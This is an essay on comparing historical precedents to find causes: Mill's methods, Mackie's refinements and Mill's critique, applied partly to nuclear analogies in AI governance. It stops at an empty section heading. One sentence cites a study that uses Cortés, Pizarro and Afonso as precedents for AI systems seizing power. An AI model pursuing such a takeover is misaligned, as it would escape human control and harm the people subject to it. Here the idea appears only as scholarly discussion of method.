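# Comparing Historical Precedents to Find Causes: Mill's Methods, Their Critics and Arguments about AI

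## Comparing several precedents instead of one

Comparative historical analysis is a way of looking for the causes of a large event, such as a revolution or the collapse of an empire, by comparing historical episodes in which it happened with others in which it did not. The analyst asks which features of the episodes go along with the event. Sociologists and political scientists developed most of the method. Albayrak (2026), in *From Analytical Comparison to Configurational Causality*, lists its typical questions: why social revolutions occur in some societies but not in others, why capitalism emerged where it did, and how democratization varies from country to country. People reason the same way when they use several past cases to judge a new one, as they now often do with artificial intelligence (AI).

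An older and more common practice uses only one past case. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge described how he did this as a political writer for the *Morning Post*, a London newspaper. Whenever something important happened, he looked for the past event that most resembled it and read the historians and pamphleteers of that time. Then he subtracted the points of difference from the points of likeness, and depending on the balance "conjectured that the result would be the same or different." He compared France under Napoleon with Rome under the first Caesars, and Spain's uprising against Napoleon with the Dutch war against Philip II. He reported that his forecasts went well.

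The philosopher John Stuart Mill quoted this passage in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843, and objected that the procedure presupposes knowledge of causes that it cannot supply. Subtracting differences from likenesses makes sense only if each has a weight, and the weight of a likeness is its effect on the result. Coleridge had partly conceded the point, since he also required the forecaster to have a "philosophic tact" for which facts were important.

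Governments reason in much the same way. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether the French defeat in Vietnam foretold an American one. *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) describes the central fact of the French war as a seven-year effort to restore colonial rule. Whether this difference from the American war mattered depended on why France had lost, which a single defeat could not show. Analogy is still the most common way policymakers use history, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2016). During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American officials invoked both Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and Vietnam. Each resembled the crisis in some respects, but they supported opposite policies.

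Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May tried to slow such reasoning down. In their method, as War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes it, decision-makers write down what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody brings up an analogy, they list the likenesses and differences. The procedure is the same as Coleridge's, but with better records. It can reveal a neglected difference, but it doesn't determine how much each likeness or difference matters.

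### What a second and third case can add

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 account of analogy. Two things have a positive analogy in the properties they share, and a negative analogy in the properties that only one of them has or that take a different form in each. If three properties strictly imply a fourth, then anything else with those three should also have the fourth, but the inference depends on that implication. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because they resemble Earth. The resemblances were real, but Earth was the only inhabited planet Reid knew of, so he could not tell whether life depends on circling a sun, turning on an axis, or something peculiar to Earth.

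Researchers compare cases to try to establish the missing connection from evidence. A *case* is one historical episode, society, technology or species treated as a unit of comparison, such as Bourbon France in the late eighteenth century. A *precedent* is a past case that somebody offers as a guide to a new one, called the *target case*. For Coleridge, the Dutch war was a precedent and the Spanish rising was the target case. The *outcome* is the event or property to be explained, such as a social revolution. A *condition* is a feature of a case that may help cause the outcome, such as hardship among peasants. The sociologist Charles Ragin, in *The Distinctiveness of Comparative Social Science*, stresses that qualitative researchers view a case as a combination of characteristics and compare whole combinations, which allows for conditions that have an effect only in combination.

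A *positive case* is one in which the outcome occurred, and a *negative case* is one in which it could have occurred but did not. France, Russia and China are positive cases of social revolution, while Japan is a negative case because the Meiji Restoration of 1868 remade the state without one. Cases where the outcome was impossible do not count, so a city-state with no farmland is not evidence about peasant revolts.

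A *necessary condition* is present whenever the outcome occurs. The sociologist S. N. Eisenstadt argued that a society needed two conditions to become a centralized bureaucratic empire, and contrasted the successful empires with societies that had only one. A *sufficient condition* is always followed by the outcome. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) gives the example of the printing press, which was enough to make thousands of identical copies of a text possible but not enough to split the Catholic Church. The split also required vernacular translations and the protection of local princes.

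By these definitions, a positive case that lacks a condition refutes the claim that the condition is necessary, and a negative case that has it refutes the claim that it is sufficient. The sociologist Barrington Moore noticed that Indian peasants had suffered materially about as much as Chinese peasants in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, yet had produced no massive revolutionary movement. If they did suffer about equally, that degree of suffering is not sufficient for revolution. A historian who knew only China could not have found this out. The comparison does not show whether suffering was necessary, or what China had that India lacked.

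An invented example shows how much we can learn from a few cases. Suppose that only four conditions, A to D, could cause some outcome, and that the outcome occurs exactly when every condition in one particular subset of them is present.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Precedent 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Precedent 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
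| Target case | yes | yes | no | yes | ? |

Precedent 1 alone fits fifteen explanations, because four conditions form fifteen sets with at least one member. In Precedent 2 the outcome occurred without D, which leaves the seven sets made up of A, B and C. In Precedent 3 A and B were present but the outcome did not occur, which rules out every set without C. The four remaining sets are C alone, A with C, B with C, and all three together. The target case lacks C, so all four predict that the outcome will not occur.

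Coleridge's balance gives no such answer, because the target case matches Precedents 1 and 3 on three of four conditions each, and those precedents had opposite outcomes.

The prediction is reliable only if the suppositions behind it are true. If C and D can each produce the outcome without the other, all three precedents will still match the table, but the target case, which has D, will have the outcome, contrary to the prediction.

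### Three uses of comparison

Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) did much to revive this kind of inquiry. The book covers eight countries and traces three routes into modern politics: bourgeois revolution leading to liberal democracy, revolution from above leading to fascism, and peasant revolution leading to communism. Moore's comparisons often began with a puzzle. In Germany a coalition of landowners and industrialists, the "marriage of iron and rye," had disastrous consequences for democracy, and Moore asked why a similar marriage of iron and cotton had not prevented the American Civil War. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) compared France, Russia and China with countries that had avoided social revolution.

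Some people compare histories for purposes other than finding causes. Skocpol and Somers (1980) distinguished three purposes in *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry* that earlier writers on method had conflated.

One use of comparison is the parallel demonstration of a theory. Jeffery Paige applied his theory of rural class conflict to Peru, Angola and Vietnam, with each country illustrating different parts of it. In Vietnam, for instance, a socialist revolution grew out of a sharecropping system. Such cases make a theory clearer, but they do not test it, because the author picked them with the theory in mind and uses none of them as a control. Skocpol and Somers wrote that a study of collective violence in France, Germany and Italy by Charles, Louise and Richard Tilly would have lost nothing of theoretical significance if it had covered only one of the three countries.

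Other scholars contrast contexts for nearly the opposite purpose. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz compared Islam in Morocco and Indonesia to show what was particular to each. Reinhard Bendix, who defended this approach, argued that comparative studies should not try to replace causal analysis, because they deal with few cases and cannot easily isolate variables.

The remaining use, which Skocpol and Somers called macro-causal analysis, does try to isolate causes. It follows designs Mill described, and Gary Hamilton's work on Chinese trade is its most effective example. Hamilton asked why the Chinese bought so few Western textiles in the nineteenth century. If Western merchants had simply marketed their goods badly, China should not have differed from other non-Western countries, but it did. If Confucian culture made people averse to foreign goods, the Chinese of earlier periods should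 have refused them too, but they had not. Hamilton argued that the cause was competition for status, which fitted both comparisons.

Only macro-causal analysis helps determine whether a similarity between two cases matters causally, but it is also the most open to error. Marion Levy and Frances Moulder used the same comparative logic to ask why Japan industrialized before China, and they reached contradictory answers. Even a sound result may not apply to other cases. Moore had compared the generalizations in *Social Origins* to a large-scale map for an airplane pilot. Skocpol and Somers replied that a pilot with a good map of North America cannot use it over another continent. This is a problem for anyone drawing conclusions about a case outside the set studied, and a new technology is always such a case.

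### The question for AI

Much argument about AI still starts from a single precedent. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, treats the atomic bomb as perhaps the only precedent that can explain why people build something they consider extremely dangerous. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects more generally that people who turn to history under uncertainty usually come back with a reassuring story, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed. If that is right, the popular precedents are already skewed toward reassuring outcomes.

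Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The similarities they cite include the scale of possible harm and the mix of civilian and military uses. The differences include the fact that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Both lists are long, and nuclear history is only one case. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it supplies concepts, warnings and bold proposals even where the two technologies differ.

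That defense works better for concepts than for warnings, because a warning depends on knowing why something failed. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Some of the reviewed works attribute its failure to Soviet fears that it would lock in American dominance. Others point to Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. An AI agreement could be fair to rivals and still fail for any of these other reasons. One of the reviewed studies adds a second case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which succeeded once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The contrast helps explain why the Baruch Plan failed, but the treaty also required far less of the superpowers, which kept their arsenals.

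Adding precedents does not by itself turn an analogy into a causal comparison. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges it less favorable for cooperation on most of them. It considers the most important barrier to be that states cannot restrict military AI without restricting economic AI. But its past cases are all successes, so they cannot show which of the eight dimensions success depended on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses four institutions as aids to "institutional imagination," including the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes and Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers the possibility that AI systems might seize power. Its three precedents are all conquerors who succeeded, and it states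 that such case studies prove nothing about AI.

Other claims about AI have similar sets of precedents. Some are sets of technologies, such as the printing press, steam power and electricity. When the claim is about intelligence itself, the precedents are species. Qadri and colleagues complain that people who compare AI to earlier technologies rarely specify which property of the technology is supposed to carry over. Comparing several precedents would improve on this if it showed which similarities are causally relevant.

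Having both civilian and military uses is not enough to keep a technology from being covered by a treaty. Chemistry and nuclear physics have both kinds of use, and governments concluded treaties on the weapons that came from each. People often say that AI will escape international control because it has both uses, but these precedents show that this reason is not sufficient. *The Tragedy of Productivity* makes the narrower claim that the two uses cannot be separated in AI. To test that claim, an analyst would need past technologies whose military and civilian uses were just as hard to separate, including some that governments managed to restrict, if there are any.

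## Mill's five methods and the assumptions that make them valid

An analyst who compares technologies that governments restricted with technologies they left alone is using a procedure that Mill set out as five rules in *A System of Logic*. He called the rules canons, and each is a way to find a cause by ruling out alternatives. Mill wrote them for the natural sciences. *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) notes that he explicitly rejected their use in the study of society, though many people believe he recommended it.

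Mill used capital letters for circumstances and small letters for the events that follow them. Here, "ABC → abc" means that A, B and C were present and that a, b and c then occurred. The aim is usually to find which circumstance produced a. *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (Norton 2002) gives the everyday example of a bather who wants to know why a day at the beach burns the skin.

### The five canons

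The method of agreement compares cases in which the outcome occurred. If they have only one other circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause or effect of the outcome. In the cases ABC → abc and ADE → ade, B and C did not produce a, because a occurred without them in the second case. D and E did not produce it, because they were missing from the first, so A is the only candidate left. If the bather burned on a windy beach and on a windless lawn, and the two days had only strong sunlight in common, then sunlight is the cause. Mill thought such results doubtful until somebody could produce A at will and see a follow, because a circumstance can always come before an outcome without causing it, as day comes before night.

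The method of difference compares a positive case with a negative case that is the same in every respect but one. If ABC → abc and BC → bc, then A is the cause of a or a necessary part of its cause, because a did not occur without A. The bather's shoulders burn and the skin under the swimsuit does not, but a swimsuit keeps off wind as well as sun, so these cases differ in two respects. A better pair would be two equally windy afternoons, one spent in the sun and one in the shade.

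Mill considered this the only method by which direct experience can identify causes with certainty. Nature seldom provides two cases this similar, so experimenters create them. For example, someone who takes a bird from its cage and plunges it into carbonic acid gas can be fairly sure that nothing else capable of suffocating it changed in those few seconds.

The joint method of agreement and difference uses several positive cases that share only A, and several negative cases that share only the absence of A. Norton's scheme is ABC → abc, ADE → ade, FG → fg and XY → xy. The bather's burns all came on sunny days that were otherwise different. The days without burns, which included an evening swim and a rainy walk, shared only the lack of strong sun.

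Mill recommended the joint method for cases where nobody can remove the suspected cause by itself. Iceland spar, for example, is a crystal that splits a ray of light in two, and no one can find a piece that is identical except for not being crystalline. Investigators instead compared all the known substances that split light this way and found that every one was crystalline. Mill ranked the joint method below the method of difference because nobody can be certain that a varied set of cases has only one thing in common.

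In the method of residues, the investigator subtracts what is already explained. If ABC → abc, and earlier work has shown that A causes a and B causes b, then C causes c. The bather comes home with a blistered heel, an aching shoulder and a burn. New sandals account for the blister and a heavy bag for the ache, which leaves the sun as the cause of the burn. The conclusion depends on C being the only circumstance left. Mill said this method led to unexpected discoveries more often than the others, since a leftover effect may point to a cause nobody had thought to look for.

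The method of concomitant variation is for causes that an investigator can change, or watch changing, but cannot remove. If a grows or shrinks whenever A does, while B and C stay the same, A and a have some causal connection. For example, the longer the bather stays in the sun, the worse the burn. Nobody can remove the Moon to see how the sea would behave without it, but high water follows the Moon's position. Mill claimed only that A and a are causally connected, because both could be effects of something else.

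### Two missing premises

Mill's canons cannot be applied as he stated them, because no two cases have exactly one circumstance in common. The bather's two burns also shared the bather, gravity and much else. In *Mill's Methods of Induction* (1967), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie repaired the argument by adding two premises to the observations, which made each method a valid deduction.

One premise is that the outcome has a cause within a stated field. The field is the background that the analyst holds fixed, and the outcome must occur in some parts of it and not in others. In the simplest version, a cause is a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome within that field. The other premise is that this cause is on a limited list of candidates. The bather then only has to claim that sunlight was the one candidate on the list that both days shared, even if they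 had other things in common.

The choice of field affects what can count as a cause. Mackie's earlier paper *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives the example of influenza. The virus can be part of the cause if the field is human beings in general, but not if the field is people already exposed to it, because it is then present in every case and cannot distinguish those who fall ill from those who don't. Similarly, a historian who compares only monarchies cannot discover whether monarchy contributed to revolution.

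Given both premises, the analyst can eliminate every candidate that is absent from a positive case, because it is then not necessary, or present in a negative case, because it is then not sufficient. Mackie's example for the method of agreement has five candidates. "Any" means the condition may be present or absent without affecting the argument.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
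| Positive case 1 | yes | no | any | any | no | yes |
| Positive case 2 | yes | any | no | no | any | yes |

Positive case 1 eliminates B and E, and positive case 2 eliminates C and D. If one of the five is the cause, it must be A. A doctor could reason this way about patients with the same disease whose living conditions and diets differ but who have all gone a long time without fresh fruit or vegetables.

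The method of difference eliminates candidates in both ways:

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive case | yes | yes | yes | no | any | yes |
| Negative case | no | yes | yes | any | yes | no |

D is ruled out because the outcome occurred without it, and B, C and E are ruled out because they were present when the outcome did not occur. The two cases do not have to match exactly, since the argument would still be valid if E were absent from the positive case. The exact match that Mill requires is necessary only when the absence of something might also be a cause.

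Mackie treated the method of residues as a version of the method of difference in which the analyst works out the negative case, where the suspected cause is absent, from known laws instead of observing it. If the analyst subtracts amounts to conclude that the suspected cause is enough by itself to produce the remainder, the argument also assumes that the effects of the various causes add up.

The premise of concomitant variation is that the size of the outcome depends entirely on the sizes of some of the candidates. If the outcome and candidate A vary while the other candidates stay constant, then the outcome depends at least partly on A. This does not show that the other candidates are irrelevant, because they never changed.

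### Causes that combine or substitute for one another

Everything so far assumes that a single candidate is the whole cause. This assumption commonly fails in two ways. *Plurality of causes* means that different causes can produce the same outcome in different cases, as many things can cause death. *Interaction* means that the effect of one condition depends on whether another is present. Mill gave the example of hydrogen and oxygen, which together form water, whose properties nobody could have predicted from the two gases separately.

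Mackie expressed these possibilities with three logical operations. Plurality becomes a disjunction ("B or C"), interaction becomes a conjunction ("B and C"), and a condition that has to be absent becomes a negation ("not B"). He then graded eight assumptions by how many of these operations they allow, from the strictest, that the cause is a single candidate, to the loosest, that the cause combines candidates using these operations in any way. The table gives five of the eight. A "matched pair" is a positive and a negative case that agree on every candidate except A, which only the positive case has.

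| What the cause may be | Positive cases needed for the method of agreement | What a matched pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | Each rival of A is absent from at least one | A is the cause |
| One candidate or its absence | Each rival is absent from at least one and present in at least one | A is the cause |
| One candidate, or several joined by "and" | Each rival is absent from at least one | A is the cause or a necessary part of it |
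| One candidate, or several joined by "or" | One case has A and none of its rivals | A is sufficient, but there may be other causes |
| Any combination using "not", "and" and "or" | A occurs with every possible combination of its rivals | A is a needed part of some sufficient condition |

The method of agreement still works when causes act in combination, because if a combination is necessary then each of its members is necessary too. But it is unreliable when different causes can produce the same effect, which Mill called plurality of causes. With ABC → abc and ADE → ade, C may have produced a in the first case and E in the second, while A did nothing. Mill imagined two great artists whose upbringings had just one circumstance in common. We can't conclude that this circumstance made them great, because people can become great artists in many ways.

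On the loosest assumption, the method of agreement needs 2^n positive cases for n rival candidates. With two rivals, B and C, that makes four:

| Case | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |

All four cases are needed. Without case 4, the cause could be "B or C", which is true of the other three cases and does not involve A. Without case 1, it could be "not B or not C". Omitting either of the other two cases also allows an explanation without A. With all four, the analyst can conclude that A is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The number of cases required doubles with each additional rival, so four rivals require 16 cases and ten require 1,024.

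Researchers seldom have so many cases. *Mill's Methods of Induction* allows for an approximation: if A is the only candidate present in a large and very diverse set of positive cases, it is probably sufficient. Mill had argued similarly that the number of cases matters only because of the plurality of causes. If the outcome follows A in many varied settings, either A is connected with it or there are as many separate causes as cases, and the second possibility becomes less believable as cases accumulate. Extra cases that differ only in ways already known to be immaterial add nothing.

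Mill believed that the joint method escapes the problem. If B were a second cause, it would have to be missing from every negative case, and those cases would have more in common than the absence of A. He was right, but the method requires negative cases as varied as the positive ones. On the loosest assumption, that means another 2^n cases, all without A. The two sets together show that A is both necessary and sufficient.

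An analyst who has seen whether the outcome occurs under every possible combination of candidate causes can identify the complete cause directly. It is the list of combinations in which the outcome occurred, joined by "or". Qualitative comparative analysis, a later technique, starts from a table of these combinations and their outcomes and simplifies it.

### What the method of difference still shows

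A matched pair still supports a conclusion under even the loosest assumption. Mackie proves this by treating the full cause as a list of routes to the outcome, joined by "or". Each route is a set of conditions joined by "and", and some of these conditions may be absences. The outcome did not occur in the negative case, so no route was complete there. Any route that leaves out A must also have been incomplete in the positive case, because the two cases differ only in A. But the outcome occurred in the positive case, so some route was complete, and that route must include A.

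If the premises are true, the conclusion is certain, but we learn very little from it. Five candidate causes can form 32 combinations. Each combination may or may not lead to the outcome, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for when the outcome occurs. A matched pair gives the result for two of the combinations, which leaves about 1.1 billion rules. A affects the outcome under all of these rules, but they differ on the other 30 combinations.

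Among the invented precedents in the previous section, 2 and 3 were a matched pair that differed only in C. On the loosest assumption, they show only that C was needed when A and B were present and D was not. The target case has D, so the pair doesn't settle its outcome. Under that assumption, we can't predict the outcome of a combination that has never occurred from any number of precedents. Anyone who makes such a prediction is relying on a stricter assumption about how the causes work, and ought to defend it.

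### INUS conditions

*Causes and Conditions*, by Mackie, describes the kind of cause that the method of difference finds. His example is a house fire that experts attribute to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the other two would not have produced the fire without the short circuit.

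Mackie therefore described the short circuit as an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but ...". The initials of the four adjectives give the term *INUS condition*. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of an outcome P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the fire, A is the short circuit, X is the inflammable material together with the missing sprinkler, and Y is all the other ways the house could have caught fire.

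Many historical causes seem to be INUS conditions. The printing press, for example, could not have split the Catholic Church by itself, and it was an INUS condition of the split if some other combination of causes could have split the Church without it.

According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused a particular event often implies that A is at least an INUS condition of such events, that A was present, that the rest of its combination (X) was present, and that no sufficient combination lacking A was present. The fire experts check the last condition by tracing the course of the fire. If two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither bullet meets this condition, because the other was enough to kill him. Mackie did not see this as a flaw in his account, since people also hesitate to say that one of the two bullets caused the death.

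A person can know that A is an INUS condition without being able to specify X or Y. Most people know that sweets cause tooth decay, but they could not list everything else that must be true of the eater, or every other way teeth decay. Mackie called such knowledge a "gappy" causal law. It may be enough to explain a past event, but to predict a new one, a person has to fill in the gaps at least far enough to tell whether the new case contains the rest of the combination.

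The definition also doesn't specify the direction of causation. Mackie acknowledged that if A is at least an INUS condition of P, and A itself has some necessary and sufficient condition, then P is also at least an INUS condition of A. Historians can usually determine the direction from the dates of the events.

Common causes are harder to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes a case in which C produces both A and, later, B. If A never occurs without C, B always follows A, although A does not cause it. Problems like this turned philosophers away from theories that define causes by regular succession. Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, replies that most of the objections raised since Mackie apply only to oversimplified versions of these theories.

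### Features that always occur together

A comparison cannot separate conditions that are always present or absent together. If a positive and a negative case differ in both A and B, Mackie's proof shows only that the cause involves at least one of them. It may involve only A, only B, both in combination, or each as an alternative to the other. More cases of the same sort will not help. The analyst needs a case that has one condition without the other.

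Mackie did not regard this as a serious defect, because an investigator can start with a rough cluster and narrow it down later. People could learn that wine causes drunkenness before they knew about alcohol. Mackie set out in letters how further cases can shift the blame from one member of a cluster to another. Applied to wine, his pattern looks like this:

| Drink | Contains wine | Contains alcohol | Drunkenness |
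|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wine | yes | yes | yes |
| Water | no | no | no |
| Gin | no | yes | yes |
| Alcohol-free wine | yes | no | no |

We cannot tell from the first two rows whether wine or alcohol is the cause. Gin shows that wine is not necessary, and alcohol-free wine shows that wine's other ingredients are not sufficient. It is still logically possible that wine matters in some other combination, but the evidence no longer gives any reason to think so.

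John Snow faced a cluster of this kind when he investigated the 1854 cholera outbreak around Broad Street in London. Most of the dead had lived near the Broad Street pump, so living near it and drinking from it largely went together. As Norton recounts, ten people had died in houses that were closer to a different pump. Snow found that eight of them had drunk, or probably drunk, the Broad Street water. Five came from families that sent out for it because they preferred it, and three were children who went to school nearby. These few deaths were more informative than hundreds of others because they separated the effect of drinking the water from the effect of living near the pump.

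### Where the list of candidates comes from

None of the five methods supplies its own list of candidate causes, and Mackie saw a dilemma in choosing one. A longer list makes it harder to show that two cases match on everything except A, but a shorter list makes it less plausible that the cause is included.

In everyday life people get around this by looking close to the effect in space and time. When a strip of blue litmus paper turns red just after somebody dips it in a liquid, hardly anything else nearby has changed. Repeating the test makes it unlikely that some unnoticed change coincided with every dip. The physicist Henri Becquerel compared a burned patch of his skin with the rest, and the time of the burn with the time before it, and worked out that a bottle of radium in his pocket had burned him. Established science can also shorten the list of possible causes. If doctors already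 know that a disease is bacterial, they may only need to find the one suspect microbe that all the patients carry.

In history, decades can separate a revolution from its causes, and two countries differ in far more ways than two strips of paper. The list of possible causes therefore has to come from theory or earlier research, and the conclusion is no more secure than the reasons for leaving other factors out.

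Mackie pointed out that evidence can correct a bad list of candidate causes. If two cases match on every candidate and still have different outcomes, then either the list is incomplete or the outcome has no fixed cause in that field. But with many candidates and few cases, two cases will rarely match on all of them, so an analyst can easily fail to notice that the list is wrong.

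## Why Mill rejected these methods for the study of society

Mill thought that difficulties like these ruled out his methods for the study of society. He argued this in Book VI of *A System of Logic*, using the example of whether taxing or banning foreign goods makes a country richer. British politicians often claimed that such protection must be good because England had flourished under it. To refute the best version of this kind of reasoning, Mill imagined an investigator who understood the methods perfectly and knew every fact that historical records could establish. He concluded that even this person would fail to answer the question.

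Mill's argument depends partly on how causes act together. When two forces act on a body, each still has its full effect, and the body's motion is the sum of these effects. Mill called this the *composition of causes*. Hydrogen and oxygen do not combine this way when they form water. He held that the composition of causes applies to everything in society, since people do not turn into another kind of substance when they live together.

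Mill thought causes whose effects add up were much harder to study than causes that combine to produce something new. When two gases turn into water, anyone can check whether the new substance is there. But when effects add up, one can hide another. For example, a body pulled equally hard to the east and the west stays where it is, so an observer sees no sign of either force. Mill thought people who compared countries as if they were comparing chemicals overlooked this, and he called their approach the "chemical method".

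### The tariff argument

To test whether a protective tariff affects a nation's wealth, the method of difference would need two nations that are alike in resources, people, habits and laws, except that one has a more protective tariff. Mill called the idea of finding such a pair "manifestly absurd". He also thought the pair impossible in principle, because two nations that agreed in everything else would have the same tariff. Laws are effects of earlier causes, so if their tariffs differ, the nations already differed in their situation, interests or opinions, and those differences could affect their wealth too.

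When a government changes its own tariff, which looks more like an experiment, the new law still takes time to affect the whole nation. Mill pointed out that many other things will have changed before anyone can see the result.

To illustrate the joint method, Mill imagined one nation with a tariff and two with free trade. Each free-trade nation has some of the first nation's advantages, and together they have all of them, yet both are poorer. The invented figures below show why it does not follow that the tariff made the difference, even though it seems to.

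| Nation | Coal | Good ports | Tariff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Second | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Third | no | yes | no | 3 |

Neither coal nor ports alone made the first nation richest, since the second nation also has coal and the third also has ports. But the two together could have done so despite the tariff. If coal adds 3 to a nation's wealth, ports add 3, and the tariff takes away 1, the totals match all the figures. The mistake was to assume that the first nation's prosperity had only one cause.

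The method of agreement also fails. Even if several prosperous nations had nothing in common except their tariffs, Mill thought this would be practically no evidence that tariffs made them rich, because each could have become rich for a different reason. A nation that prospered without a tariff would show that prosperity is possible without one, but not that tariffs contributed nothing elsewhere.

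Mill made the same point about medicine. Suppose mercury helps cure some disease. Many patients will recover without it, and many who take it will die for lack of something else they needed. Good hospital records might show slightly more recoveries among those who took it, but Mill considered so small a difference a poor guide to treatment. He made an exception for a few very powerful remedies, such as quinine and lime juice, which succeed so often that direct trials are enough to prove that they work.

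According to Mill, concomitant variation fails in the study of society because every important feature of a society affects all the others, at least indirectly. A nation's wealth is the combined effect of countless influences, so it will not rise and fall with any one of them. The method would work if each cause had its own kind of effect, so that one cause governed a nation's wealth and another its peace. An investigator could then match each cause to the effect that varied with it.

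The method of residues requires only one country. The investigator works out how much of England's prosperity is due to advantages other than its tariff, and attributes the rest to the tariff. Mill objected that nobody can subtract every cause but one. The investigator also has to know how much the other causes contributed, and if comparison cannot establish this, he must work it out by reasoning about how people behave. If he can do that for all the other causes, he can do it for the tariff too, without subtracting anything.

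### Deduction checked against history

Mill wanted students of society to take astronomy as their model instead of chemistry. An astronomer finds a planet's path by using the laws of motion and gravity to work out the effect of each force and then combining the effects, rather than by comparing planets that have some feature with planets that lack it. Mill thought students of society should likewise start from laws of human behavior, work out what each cause would do by itself, add up the results, and compare the total with what happened. He called this the concrete deductive method.

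Mill's main example was economics, which starts from the assumption that people prefer a larger gain to a smaller one. An economist can use this assumption and a country's circumstances to work out what a tariff *tends* to do, but not how much it will do, because other causes may offset it. Mill noted that astronomers cannot calculate exactly how even three bodies will move under each other's gravity, and that a society contains thousands of forces. He still thought that knowing the tendencies was useful, since a government can encourage helpful ones and resist harmful ones even if it cannot predict the outcome.

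History can check the deduction only indirectly. Mill's example is Britain's corn laws, which restricted grain imports. Earlier trials of such laws, or trials in other countries, took place under different circumstances, so they are weak evidence of the laws' effect in Mill's Britain. But the theory behind the prediction has other consequences that can be tested. Before economists predict what a measure will do to a country, they should be able to explain the country's existing trade and industry. If they can't, either they are missing facts or their theory is not good enough.

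Some questions involve too many causes to start with deduction, especially the question of how one state of society gives rise to the next. For these, Mill recommended the *inverse deductive method*, in which the investigator first finds a regularity in history and then tries to show that it follows from known laws of human nature. Mill regarded Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who coined the word "sociology", as the only person who had attempted this kind of history systematically. Comte had proposed that human thought on every subject passes through a theological, a metaphysical and finally a scientific stage.

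Until someone has derived a regularity in this way, it is only what Mill called an empirical law. It may be true of every case so far and still fail in the next one, because it depends on deeper causes that may have changed. Mill therefore held that anyone who extends such a law to a new case must know those causes and check that they still operate. Under this rule, even if governments had never managed to restrict a profitable technology, we could apply that pattern to AI only after working out why they had failed and whether the same reasons hold now.

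Mill's alternative has its own weakness, because it needs reliable laws of human behavior. Mill admitted that the study of national character, which he considered the most important part of the subject, had barely begun. He also complained that English economists assumed a degree of competition found only in Great Britain and the United States, and did not realize that a shopkeeper elsewhere might care more about comfort than profit. They could have learned this by comparing countries. Comparison can show that a supposed law of human nature is only a local habit, so it has a larger part in Mill's own method than his attack on it suggests.

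### How social scientists adopted the methods anyway

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim rejected Mill's verdict in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). Durkheim named Comte as his main inspiration, but Turner (1986) observes in *Mill and "the ascent to causes"* that the book gives more space to problems raised by Mill. Durkheim denied the plurality of causes, arguing that if suicide seems to have several causes, there must be several kinds of suicide, each with its own cause. He recommended concomitant variation as the best method for sociology.

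Later social scientists largely forgot the dispute. According to Kurzman, few of them had heard of Mill's methods in 1970, but within ten years the methods of agreement and difference were part of the standard training. Comparative history was reviving at the time, and Beck (2017) describes researchers of the 1970s rediscovering Mill along with Durkheim and Max Weber. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* cites Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* as a prominent example of work that used the methods.

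These researchers adopted the canons from Book III of the *Logic* but disregarded Book VI. In the graduate course syllabus *Comparative-Historical Methods*, Kurzman (2026) asks students which of the five methods Mill prefers for social science and warns that it is a trick question.

Kurzman dates the decline of Mill's canons to the 1990s at the latest. He finds that many of the best-known comparative studies had never followed the canons closely. Some worked more like the deductive method of Book VI. Others resembled Mill's own research on society, which paid little attention to method, and Kurzman credits these studies' success to their creativity. If he is right, good comparative histories are weak evidence for the canons, because their quality may have come from something else.

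The methods have lost authority but have not disappeared. Simmons quotes two specialists who report that almost every graduate course in comparative politics begins with the methods. ASA Comparative-Historical Sociology's *New Book*, an announcement of the collection *After Positivism*, describes social scientists who doubt that comparison can reliably establish causes but are reluctant to give it up, partly because they still find it useful.

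### Which objections still hold

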